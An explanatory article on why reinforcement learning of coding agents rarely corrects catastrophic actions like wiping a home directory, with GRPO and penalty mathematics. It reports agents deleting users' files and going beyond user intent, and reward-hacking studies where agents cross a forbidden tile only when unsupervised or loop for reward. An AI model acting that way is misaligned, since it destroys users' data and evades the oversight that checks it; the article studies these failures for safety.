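# Rare catastrophic actions and sparse safety signal in agent reinforcement learning

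## What is a catastrophic action, and how do agents learn from reward?

A coding agent is a language model that operates a computer. It reads files, types commands into a shell (a text interface for controlling the computer), reads the output, and continues until the task is done. Companies train such agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex system card* (2025) describes a model trained this way on real coding tasks, partly so that it would rerun tests until they passed. This procedure corrects frequent mistakes, but disastrous mistakes that almost never happen are harder to correct because training has few or no examples of them to score. Much research, some of it older than language-model agents, is about how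 to make up for this lack of examples.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to clean up temporary files. On a Mac or Linux machine, the usual tool is `rm -rf`, which deletes the listed folders and everything in them without asking for confirmation. The agent could safely run `rm -rf build/ tmp/`. But the shell reads `~/` as the user's home directory, so `rm -rf build/ tmp/ ~/` would also erase the user's documents, photographs and projects. One user of Anthropic's Claude Code lost most of the files on a Mac this way, according to a diagnosis that Simon Willison (2025) reproduces. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that its GPT-5.6 model had deleted users' files, most often by mistakenly wiping the home directory (Willison, 2026).

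An action is catastrophic when it does severe harm that nobody can undo with reasonable effort or expense, and when even one occurrence is unacceptable. Deleting the wrong temporary file is an ordinary error, because someone can regenerate the file and fewer errors later make up for the inconvenience. Such errors average out over many tasks, so an agent that botches five cleanups in ten thousand is still a good tool. But when an agent deletes someone's home directory, 9,999 successful cleanups on other people's machines do not make up for that person's loss. Whether a deletion is catastrophic also depends on where it happens. Deleting the same directory is a nuisance on a computer with hourly backups and harmless on a disposable test machine.

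The emphasis on a single occurrence comes from alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), which gives the example of a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. In Christiano's model, an agent goes through a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of observations and actions and a reward between 0 and 1. An oracle can judge whether any transcript is catastrophic. Christiano evaluates a learning method separately on the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if none happens.

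Scoring catastrophes separately from average performance can change which agent ranks higher. For example, one agent might complete 95 per cent of its cleanups but wipe a home directory once in ten thousand tasks, while another completes 94 per cent and never wipes one. If a wiped home directory counts as an ordinary failed task, the first agent has the better average. Under Christiano's scoring the second is better, because the goal is to match the best policy among those that never make a catastrophic decision.

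The judge may mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision after plausible observations that it could fairly have been expected to handle. A disk that fails halfway through a cleanup is bad luck and doesn't count. As a reader commented under the essay, the rule has to consider decisions because if the judge went by outcomes alone, some environment could produce the bad outcome whatever the agent did, and no policy would be safe.

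The judge can also assess invented transcripts, so training against catastrophes can begin before the agent acts in the real world. With unlimited calls to the judge, one could in principle solve the problem simply by searching every possible environment for a catastrophic transcript, adding it to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeating until none remains. The search is exponentially large, so Christiano left practical algorithms as an open problem.

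### Low stakes and high stakes

In a later essay, *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano described the opposite case. Stakes are low when no small group of decisions matters much by itself, and the outcome depends on the system's average behavior over periods far longer than its developers need to collect new data and retrain it. If the agent starts to behave badly, they can retrain it before anything irreversible happens.

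The essay gives this a formula. Let *D* be the most that one decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions that pass before retraining takes effect, and *T* the total number of decisions. The aim is for the system's total performance to fall short of an ideal system's by no more than a constant times

$$D \cdot k \cdot \sqrt{T}.$$

In words, the total shortfall grows with the worst single loss, with the delay, and with the square root of the number of decisions. Since the square root grows more slowly than *T* itself, the shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero. (For simple, convex learning problems this is a theorem. For neural networks Christiano offers it as a reasonable expectation.)

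With 10,000 cleanups, *k* set to 1 and the constant ignored, if the worst error wastes a minute of the user's time, the bound is 100 minutes in total, or 0.6 seconds per cleanup, which nobody would mind. But if the worst error deletes a home directory, the same bound permits about 100 deleted home directories, so it is still valid but useless. *Online learning 3: Adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes* criticizes standard learning guarantees in general for the same reason, since the losses they allow are often proportional to the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes, and a catastrophe makes that gap enormous.

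A setting is high-stakes when the low-stakes assumption fails. In episode 17 of AXRP (2022), Daniel Ziegler described the danger as a system that could cause irrecoverable catastrophes in a small number of actions, and concluded that training has to produce a system that gets things right every time, or nearly every time. Low-stakes settings can also be unsafe. Christiano acknowledges that a world could deteriorate through many small steps, none of which humans understand, but that is a problem of knowing what to reward, and it would exist even if every bad action were common.

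*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists "safe exploration" as one of its five problems. An agent learns by sometimes trying actions that do not look best. In an Atari game the worst result is a lower score, but a robot helicopter that experiments may hit the ground. Engineers often hard-code ways to avoid such accidents, for instance with a routine that makes the helicopter climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. That works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all beforehand, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. The paper also suggests exploring in simulation, but notes that no simulator captures a complex situation perfectly.

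Developers can train coding agents on disposable machines, where a wiped disk does no harm, so exploration need not hurt anyone. The concern has therefore shifted to how the agent behaves after training, on a real laptop. Christiano's essay includes a version of this case, in which catastrophes during training don't matter and only the probability of one after training counts.

### How reward changes an agent

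The agent's *policy* assigns a probability to each action in each situation. A language model's smallest action is to produce one token, which is a word or piece of a word, and a shell command is a short string of tokens. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, from the user's request to the agent's last message. The *reward* is the score the rollout receives, for example 1 if the temporary files are gone and the project still runs, and 0 otherwise.

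Training tries to raise the average reward. Write θ for the model's adjustable numbers, π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *s*) for the probability that the policy takes action *a* in situation *s*, *p*<sub>θ</sub>(τ) for the probability of a whole rollout τ, and *R*(τ) for its reward. The average reward is the sum, over all possible rollouts, of each rollout's probability times its reward:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau).$$

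To improve it, one needs to know how *J* changes when θ changes. The standard derivation, which Nathan Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in full, uses the fact that the slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm. That gives

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau).$$

The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and the environment's responses. The response probabilities do not depend on θ, so they drop out of the gradient of the log-probability, leaving only the sum of ∇ log π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *s*) over the agent's actions. We can therefore train the agent without knowing how the computer works.

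This is the *policy gradient*. In practice the training program cannot sum over all rollouts, so it samples a batch and averages. It also subtracts a baseline *b*, usually an average reward, which leaves the expected update unchanged and makes it less noisy. The update for each action is then

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \cdot \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s), \qquad A = R - b.$$

Each update finds the change to the policy that would make this action more likely. It steps in that direction if the rollout scored above average and in the reverse direction if it scored below, with a step size that depends on how far the score was from average. The number *A* is the *advantage*. Because of the factor *p*<sub>θ</sub>(τ) in the sum above, a rollout influences the update in proportion to how often the current policy produces it, including rollouts in which the agent wipes a home directory.

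Training methods differ mainly in where the average comes from. Group-relative training, or GRPO, which the 2024 paper DeepSeekMath introduced, samples several rollouts of the same task and compares them with one another. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes the advantage of rollout *i* as its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

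If the agent tries the cleanup four times and gets rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each successful rollout gets an advantage of about +0.58, and the failed one gets about −1.73. If all four had scored 1, every reward would equal the mean and the agent would learn nothing from the group, regardless of which commands it had run. *OR Else* (2026) notes that how informative the estimate is depends on the group's size and how much its rewards vary.

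GRPO also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a failed attempt contains forty harmless commands and one bad one, the update makes all forty-one less likely. The harmless commands become likelier again because they also appear in successful rollouts, but it takes many groups of rollouts to separate them from the bad one.

### On-policy data, off-policy data and importance weights

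The derivation assumes that the rollouts come from the policy under training. Such data is *on-policy*. Anything else is *off-policy*: transcripts from another model or from people, logs of an older version of the agent, rollouts that somebody steered into trouble on purpose. Ordinary training is itself slightly off-policy, since the program usually collects a batch with one version of the model and then takes several steps on it. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the usual correction for GRPO, which is to multiply each advantage by an *importance weight*:

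$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{current}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a \mid s)}.$$

The weight is the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the data.

Suppose the current policy writes a careless delete command in 1 per cent of cleanups, and the data comes from a policy that does so in 10 per cent. About 100 of every 1,000 rollouts in the data contain the careless command. Each of these gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.1, and each of the other 900 gets 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1. After weighting, the careless rollouts count as 10 and the rest as 990, which are the proportions the current policy would have produced. If careless rollouts score 0 and the others score 1, the raw average is 0.90 and the weighted average is 0.99, which is correct for the current policy.

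With the percentages reversed, each careless rollout would get a weight of 10, and the estimate would depend on a handful of samples. Amodei and colleagues warned that the variance of such estimates is very large, or even infinite, unless the two distributions are close. Long rollouts increase the variance because a rollout's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. Fifty steps with a weight of 1.1 each give a rollout weight of about 117. If the data contains no careless commands, there are no careless rollouts to reweight.

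GRPO applies the weights token by token and limits them to keep them from harming training, using a method from the older proximal policy optimisation. As Lambert explains, the limit clips each weight to a narrow band around 1, for instance from 0.8 to 1.2. Once a batch has cut the probability of a badly scored token by about a fifth, that token stops contributing to the update. One terrible rollout therefore changes the policy only a little, and a lasting change requires the mistake to recur over many batches.

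### Why a catastrophe may be missing from training

The rate at which harm shows up in the training data is a product of three factors:

$$\text{observed rate} = h \times q \times v.$$

*h* is the probability that a rollout reaches a *hazardous state*, a situation in which the agent could easily take a catastrophic action. *q* is the probability that the agent then takes that action. *v* is 1 if the training environment can produce the harm and the score reflects it, and 0 otherwise. If any of these factors is small, the catastrophe rarely or never affects the score, and the remedy depends on which factor it is.

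The dangerous situation may be rare. For example, a few badly configured machines use the home directory as the location for temporary files. An agent that empties this location without checking it first does no harm on almost all other machines. If one training machine in a thousand has the fault and the agent fails to check one time in a hundred, it deletes the contents of the home directory once in 100,000 rollouts. If every rollout started on a faulty machine, the agent would encounter the fault a thousand times as often.

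The bad choice may be rare even though the danger is always present. Even on an ordinary machine, every cleanup with `rm -rf` is a few characters away from a stray `~/`, so *h* is close to 1, while *q* might be one in 100,000. The total is the same as before, but choosing the starting situations more carefully gains almost nothing, because the agent is already in the dangerous situation and nearly always acts well. Somebody would instead have to write the mistake into the training data.

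Alternatively, the training environment may be unable to produce the harm. A disposable test machine typically has no owner and nothing of value in its home directory. The scoring program checks only that the temporary files are gone and that the tests pass. Amodei and colleagues described the general problem that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest. An agent that runs the command with the stray `~/` on such a machine may well get full marks. If it does, and another rollout in its group failed, its advantage is positive and the update makes the command more likely. More rollouts would eventually turn up a rare situation or a rare choice, but they do not help here, and can make matters worse, until somebody builds an environment that contains something of value and a score that registers its loss.

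## Why does ordinary training teach so little about rare catastrophes?

Suppose a company trains an agent on machines that hold files worth keeping, and its scoring program penalizes the agent for deleting them. The agent will still learn very little about deletion if it almost never deletes anything important, because few training examples will include the penalty. Each further reduction in the risk takes longer than the last, and meanwhile the rewards for ordinary tasks keep changing the agent.

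### Two examples in 200,000 attempts

Write *p* for the base rate, the probability that an ordinary rollout contains the catastrophic action, and *N* for the number of rollouts in training. If the rollouts are independent, one should expect *pN* catastrophes, and the chance of seeing none at all is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

If an agent acts catastrophically in 1 of every 100,000 rollouts, a training run of 200,000 rollouts will contain two catastrophes on average. The chance that it contains none is about 13.5 per cent, and the chance that it contains exactly one is 27 per cent, so about two training runs in five contain at most one example. At a base rate of 1 in a million, the expected number drops to 0.2 and the chance of none rises to about 82 per cent. But if users then give the agent ten million tasks, they should expect about ten catastrophes.

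Even very rare failures matter because so many people use agents. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that with more than a billion users running agents continuously, a one-in-a-billion failure, such as deleting a production database, could happen many times. OpenAI called file deletions by GPT-5.6 extremely rare, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. If that meant one deletion per million tasks, a run of 200,000 rollouts would probably have contained none.

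Some published training runs are much smaller than that. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) collects 24,000 on-policy rollouts in each full run to train a 14-billion-parameter coding agent. If 1 rollout in 100,000 is catastrophic, such a run has a 79 per cent chance of containing no catastrophe. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) collects 2,304 attempts for its robot-controlling agent. At the same rate, the chance would be about 98 per cent.

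In group-relative training, the signal about catastrophes depends on how many groups contain one. *SWE-RM* (2025) uses groups of 16 for a coding agent, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses the same size for a reasoning model. At that size, the 200,000 rollouts make 12,500 groups. If the chance *p* of a catastrophe in each rollout is one in 100,000, each group has a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>16</sup>, or about 0.00016, of containing one, so we should expect about two such groups. The other 12,498 compare ordinary successes with ordinary failures. If *p* is one in a million, the expected number falls to 0.2.

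A group of 16 equally successful cleanups produces no update at all, and AgenticRoboRL's training program simply leaves such groups out.

The events may also cluster. In the earlier example, one machine in a thousand was faulty and the agent failed to check one time in a hundred. All 16 rollouts in a group start on the same machine, so a group on a faulty machine has a 15 per cent chance of at least one deletion. The expected number of deletions is still two, but the chance of seeing none in the whole run rises from 13.5 to about 16 per cent.

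### Why progress slows as the mistake becomes rarer

Reduce the cleanup to one choice between a careful command and a careless one. A softmax policy gives each action a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Let *z* be the careless command's score, with the careful command's score fixed at zero. Then

$$p = \frac{e^z}{1+e^z}.$$

If the careful command earns 0 and the careless one −*C*, the average reward is *J* = −*Cp*. The slope of *p* with respect to *z* is *p*(1 − *p*), so the expected push on the score is

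$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = -C\,p(1-p).$$

When *p* is small, this is about −*Cp*, so the push is about a thousand times weaker at a base rate of 1 in 100,000 than at 1 in 100.

The factor *p* is how often the agent writes the careless command, and 1 − *p* measures how strongly one sighting moves the score. For a rare action 1 − *p* is close to 1, so each sighting has nearly its full effect. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) finds this pattern in language models, where a token's gradient is roughly proportional to one minus its probability. In *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026), tokens with a probability below 0.2 produce a gradient about four times as large as the full gradient. (That is possible because the gradients of different tokens partly cancel.)

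These measurements cover only tokens that the model actually produced, so they don't show that training corrects rare mistakes especially well. A token with a probability of 0.1 appears many times in a batch of hundreds of thousands of tokens, but a careless command with a probability of 1 in 100,000 is usually absent.

To find how fast *p* itself falls, multiply the push on *z* by the slope of *p*. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) enters a second time. With *t* for training time, meaning the number of updates times the learning rate,

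$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -C\,p^2(1-p)^2 \approx -C\,p^2,$$

and solving this for small *p* gives

$$p(t) \approx \frac{1}{1/p_0 + Ct},$$

where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the starting rate. Halving *p* requires *Ct* = 1/*p*<sub>0</sub>. That is 100 units of training from a start of 1 in 100, and 100,000 units from 1 in 100,000. The next halving takes twice as long again.

Suppose each sighting lowers the score by about 0.1, which cuts *p* by about a tenth. About seven sightings then halve *p*, whatever the starting rate, but the agent needs far more rollouts to produce seven sightings of a rare mistake:

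| Starting rate | Rollouts needed to halve it | Rate after 200,000 rollouts | Catastrophes in the next ten million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 1 in 20,100 | about 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 in 30,000 | about 330 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 120,000 | about 83 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,020,000 | about 10 |

The same training run makes the common mistake 200 times rarer and hardly changes the rarest one. These figures are averages, so an agent that starts at 1 in 100,000 and happens to produce no catastrophe during training gets no correction at all. A larger *C* would shorten every wait in this formula, though it has drawbacks. Group normalization and clipping change how far one observed catastrophe moves the score, but they do not produce more of them to learn from.

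Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that this slow decline is general. They studied policies with a separate score for every action in every situation, and assumed exact gradients, as if each update averaged over all possible rollouts. The shortfall from the best policy then shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* now counts updates. It cannot shrink faster, because for rewards between 0 and 1, learning rates up to 1 and large enough *t*, the shortfall in a single-choice problem is at least

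$$\frac{\Delta^2}{6t}.$$

Here Δ is the difference in reward between the best action and the next best. If the careful command earns 1 and the careless one 0, then Δ is 1 and the shortfall is *p*. By this bound, reducing *p* to one in a million takes at least about 167,000 exact updates.

For tasks with several situations, Mei and colleagues' formula for the gradient multiplies how often the policy reaches a situation, how likely it is to take a given action there, and that action's advantage. These correspond roughly to the factors *h*, *q* and *v* above. The researchers also construct a problem in which training never visits one situation, so the gradient for that situation is exactly zero no matter how badly the agent would behave there.

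They found that an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping choices random, speeds up learning, so that the error shrinks exponentially instead of as 1/*t*. However, training then approaches a policy that gives every action some probability. With a bonus of strength 0.1 and a reward difference of 1, the probability of the careless command would settle at about 1 in 22,000. An agent that started at 1 in 100,000 would therefore become more likely to issue it.

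Language models do not have a separate score for every situation, but Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a related result for them. For any one prompt, the size of the expected gradient is at most a constant times

$$\sigma^{2/3},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's possible answers, and the constant depends on the answer's length and the network. If a catastrophe scores −1, everything else scores 1, and *p* is 1 in 100,000, σ is only about 0.006. The popular optimizer Adam, which rescales updates, does not solve the problem. It rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt with little variation still contributes little compared with the others.

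Razin and colleagues tested this on the older models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the seven datasets in their benchmark contained many prompts on which the model's answers nearly all got the same poor reward, and reinforcement learning barely improved those answers. A good cleanup agent succeeds almost every time, but the theorem applies equally to it. The agent's small gradient also correctly reflects the goal of training, because with *C* set to 1, eliminating the catastrophe altogether would raise the average reward by only 0.00001.

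A neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so penalties for common careless commands might also make the rare, disastrous one less likely. The two-action formula leaves this out, so it could be too pessimistic.

### What happens between sightings

DeepSeek-R1 reports one training run with 512 rollouts per step. In a run of that size, a catastrophe that happens once in 100,000 rollouts would occur about once every 195 steps. In the other steps, the agent learns only from ordinary task rewards, which can make it more dangerous.

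Suppose the agent can check where the temporary directory is before emptying it, or skip the check. Skipping saves time and raises the success rate by one percentage point, but destroys a home directory once in 10,000 uses. If the agent skips the check in a tenth of its rollouts, the base rate is 1 in 100,000. The same derivation as before gives the expected push towards skipping:

$$s(1-s)(g - \varepsilon C),$$

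where *s* is the share of rollouts that skip the check, *g* = 0.01 is the gain, and ε = 0.0001 is the chance of disaster. With *C* set to 1, the gain outweighs the expected penalty by 100 to 1. At the learning rate used for the table, the agent goes from skipping the check 10 per cent of the time to 90 per cent in about 27,000 rollouts. On average it causes little more than one catastrophe along the way. The base rate is now nine times higher, and the average reward has gone up.

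The GPT-5.6 deletions involved a similar shortcut. Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by Willison, wrote that before wiping the home directory, the model had tried to point `$HOME`, the setting that holds the home directory's location, to a temporary directory. This is convenient and usually harmless, so task rewards could strengthen the habit. Sottiaux called the deletion an honest mistake and did not trace it to training.

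OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the model goes beyond what the user intended in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, the card also warns that the model may assume an action is allowed unless someone has explicitly prohibited it. Rewarding an agent for finishing tasks could produce this increase, but the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show the cause.

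Controlled experiments give better evidence. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on harmless search tasks. They found that this made the models' answers more accurate but eroded their earlier safety training, and that a targeted penalty restored it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists forgetting safety constraints in this way among the main risks when agents keep learning.

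An agent may also forget a catastrophe it has learned to avoid. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studied deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each action and retrain on a stored memory of past experience. Once such an agent avoids a catastrophe, safe experience gradually replaces the old disasters in memory, and the estimates drift until the agent repeats the mistake. This happened even in a toy problem with two actions and one continuous variable, and something similar happened in Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart.

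Storing all past experience only delays the forgetting, because disasters become an ever smaller share of what is stored. Large penalties do not prevent the forgetting either. The experiments used small networks trained from scratch, so a language model with broad knowledge of computers may forget more slowly. However, standard GRPO keeps no long-term store of rollouts, so it lacks the delay that stored experience provides.

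### Agents that settle on a strategy too early

Task rewards can also entrench a habit before the agent has tried anything safer. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied this with AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of small games in which an agent moves around a grid. In some of these games, the agent trains on an *observed reward*, while a *hidden reward* also depends on whether it behaved as the designers intended. In others, the two rewards are the same.

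Çağatan and Zhao turned the games into text and gave the models the grid and the possible moves, without explaining the goal. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on four of the games, using GRPO with groups of four and at most 50 moves per attempt. Before training, all the models scored near the bottom in every game.

In the game Absent Supervisor, a short path to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. Crossing it always lowers the hidden reward, but lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present. The two smallest models learned to take the short path, and their hidden reward stayed near zero while their observed reward rose sharply. Two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached about +25 observed and +10 hidden reward. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about +40 observed and +25 hidden.

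In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps but earns reward for crossing arrow tiles. Models of all four sizes learned to move back and forth over one tile. The two larger models reached an observed reward of about +22 and a hidden reward near 0. Completing laps would have given a hidden reward of almost 50.

Island Navigation has no separate hidden reward. The agent must reach a goal without stepping into water, which ends the attempt. Most of the models treated water as the goal. The agent loses a point for each move, so attempts that ended quickly in the water scored better than long, aimless ones, and GRPO reinforced the quick failures. Only one run with the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal reliably, scoring about +45. Models of every size did well on the fourth game, Distributional Shift.

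Çağatan and Zhao then tried several remedies:

- GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that compares individual moves made from the same position, led to the same behavior in Absent Supervisor and Island Navigation.
- A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the unsafe strategy in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it.
- Showing the agent its last ten moves instead of its last two made no difference in that game.
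- A small entropy bonus changed nothing in the three games with failures, and one ten times larger made the models write nonsense.

Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy immediately, and so never explored far enough to find the safe one. This explanation fits Island Navigation best, where reaching the goal would have earned much more reward. In Absent Supervisor, further exploration could have earned the 14-billion-parameter model little more, because its observed reward was already close to the estimated maximum even though the researchers had to stop its training early.

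Boat Race has a similar problem. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model tested without training on the game, completed laps almost perfectly and got an observed reward of about 24. The trained models earned 22 by going back and forth. Even if they had discovered laps, the small difference in reward would have done little to make them switch.

For both the gridworld agents and the cleanup agent, training can only compare things the agent has done. If all four attempts in a gridworld group take the short path, there is no safe attempt to compare them with. Similarly, most groups of cleanups contain no deletion to compare with the other attempts. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is also small in both cases, because it shrinks when an action is rare, whether the action is good or bad.

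Mei and colleagues give an example with three actions that have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the policy starts with a 5 per cent probability of choosing the best action and 1 per cent of choosing the second-best, training gets close to the best policy within 100 updates. If those two probabilities are swapped, the policy first moves towards the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 updates to escape.

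In the gridworlds, unsafe behavior is common and the agents seldom or never try the safe behavior, so they need to discover it. A cleanup agent that acts unsafely once in 100,000 times, by contrast, already has plenty of safe examples and needs examples of the mistake. The gridworld results therefore show how easily task rewards can entrench an unsafe habit, but they do not measure how well training removes a rare unsafe action. Çağatan and Zhao also leave open whether their findings carry over to coding agents.

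## Does a larger penalty make up for rarity?

If training pushes against a mistake with a force of about *pC*, an obvious remedy for a tiny *p* is a huge *C*. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a penalty of 100,000 (1/*p*) lowers the average reward by 1, as much as failing every task would. A large penalty also seems to remove the shortcut described above, in which skipping a check gained 0.01 in reward but destroyed a home directory once in 10,000 uses. Any penalty above 100 makes the expected loss larger than the gain, so training pushes towards checking on average.

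A larger penalty would make up for rarity if training could average over all possible rollouts. In practice, training averages over a sample with few or no catastrophes, and raising the penalty does not add more of them to the sample.

### The same few examples, only louder

Suppose each rollout costs *C* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. Over *N* independent rollouts, the average penalty should come out at *pC*. Its standard error, the typical distance between the sample's average and the true one, is

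$$C\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} \approx C\sqrt{\frac{p}{N}}.$$

Dividing the average by its standard error gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\frac{pC}{C\sqrt{p/N}} = \sqrt{pN}.$$

The penalty cancels. What remains is the square root of the expected number of catastrophes in training. For a base rate of 1 in 100,000 and 200,000 rollouts, the ratio is about 1.4, whether *C* is 1 or a million. A ratio of 10 takes a hundred catastrophes, and therefore ten million rollouts. At 1 in a million, the ratio for 200,000 rollouts is 0.45. (Oversampling dangerous situations, by contrast, raises the number of catastrophes itself.)

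*Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. A quantity that equals 1/*p* with probability *p*, and 0 otherwise, has an average of 1 however small *p* is, but its variance is 1/*p* − 1, which grows without limit as *p* falls. When *p* is 1 in 100,000, the standard deviation is 316 times the average. *Machine Learning* (2025), a set of lecture notes, says more generally that large rewards make gradient estimates noisier.

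A noisy estimate can still point in the right direction. In the two-action model, one parameter controls only the careless command, so a single occurrence with a huge penalty would practically eliminate that command. A language model has no parameter dedicated to the command, so the penalty changes parameters that the agent uses in all its other work. A larger *C* also penalizes the harmless commands in the same rollout more heavily, and two examples are too few to show that those commands did not cause the penalty.

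### How group-relative training cancels the penalty

In GRPO, the size of the penalty can disappear even from the individual update. Take a group of eight rollouts in which one is catastrophic and scores −*C*, while the other seven score 0. The mean is −*C*/8 and the standard deviation is √7·*C*/8, so the advantages are

$$\frac{-C + C/8}{\sqrt{7}\,C/8} = -\sqrt{7} \approx -2.65 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0 + C/8}{\sqrt{7}\,C/8} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{7}} \approx +0.38.$$

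The advantages are the same for a penalty of 0.001 and a penalty of a million. *ViRA* (2026), which trains models to inspect very large images, proves that in a group of *G* otherwise equal rollouts, a single rollout with any extra penalty gets an advantage of −√(*G* − 1). This is a problem there because it makes trivial penalties too important. In a group of twelve correct answers, the only one with an unnecessary zoom into the image gets an advantage of −3.32, while a wrong answer in a group that is half right gets only −1. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) likewise shows that when rewards take only two values, the size of each advantage depends only on how many rollouts received each value.

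In such groups, GRPO in effect replaces *C* with √(*G* − 1), which is about 2.65 for groups of eight and 3.87 for groups of sixteen. When nearly all cleanups succeed, an ordinary failed cleanup is usually the only bad rollout in its group, so it gets the same advantage as a rollout that wipes the home directory. Because skipping the check prevents a hundred ordinary failures for every disaster it causes, training still favors skipping by about 100 to 1, whatever the penalty.

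Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, observed the cancellation in language-model agents that carried out household tasks in a text environment and earned a small extra reward for predicting their next observation. Wang varied this reward's coefficient tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, but the normalized advantages stayed at about ±7 to ±9. In all three runs the agents ended up predicting well but completing at most 1 per cent of their tasks. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored performance to the level of agents without the extra reward. The extra reward was a bonus, but the algebra is the same for a penalty, and the cancellation holds as long as that one term accounts for most of the spread in reward within a group.

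Dividing by the spread gives rare events some extra weight. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), in very large groups it amounts to training on 2·arcsin√*p* instead of *p*. The slope of that function is 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), so a catastrophe with a base rate of 1 in 100,000 would count about 316 times as much as without the division. But this requires groups that usually contain a catastrophe, which at that rate means 100,000 rollouts or more per group.

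The eight rollouts above had no differences in task performance to learn from. Suppose instead that the seven safe cleanups score 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The advantages then depend on the eighth rollout as follows:

| Score of the eighth rollout | Its advantage | Best safe cleanup | Worst safe cleanup | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (no catastrophe) | 0 | +1.60 | −1.60 | 3.21 |
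| −1 | −2.51 | +0.86 | −0.15 | 1.01 |
| −10 | −2.64 | +0.46 | +0.29 | 0.17 |
| −100 | −2.65 | +0.39 | +0.37 | 0.018 |
| −100,000 | −2.65 | +0.38 | +0.38 | 0.00002 |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 100,000 barely changes the catastrophic rollout's advantage, but it erases the difference in advantage between a good cleanup and a poor one. At penalties of 10 or more, even the worst safe cleanup gets a positive advantage, so the update makes it more likely.

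This loss is small for a very rare catastrophe, because only about two of the 12,500 groups in the earlier example contain one. It becomes serious when agents break a rule often, because they then stop learning the task from many groups.

### Clipping, optimizers and value functions

Even without group normalization, other parts of a training program may shrink a huge penalty or let it disrupt training. The simplest is reward clipping, which limits every reward to a fixed range. If the range is −1 to 1, a penalty of 100,000 becomes 1.

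The clip on importance weights does not limit the first step on a batch, because the current policy is still identical to the one that produced the batch and every weight equals 1. *ViRA* notes that a program that takes only one step per batch never activates the clip. In such a program, the clip therefore does not protect against a single enormous advantage.

Many training programs also cap the size of the whole batch's gradient. The gradient from a huge penalty then makes up nearly all of the capped total, so the other rollouts in the batch have almost no effect on that step.

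Adam divides each parameter's update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. Suppose a catastrophe makes one batch's uncapped gradient 1,000 times its usual size. With Adam's standard settings, the next step is only about three times a full-sized ordinary step, and a gradient 10,000 times the usual size would produce the same step. But the spike fades slowly from the running average. Ordinary updates are about 1/32 of their normal size right afterwards, and still about 1/26 after another 391 steps, the full length of a run of 200,000 rollouts in batches of 512. One catastrophe early in the run would leave the agent learning very little else.

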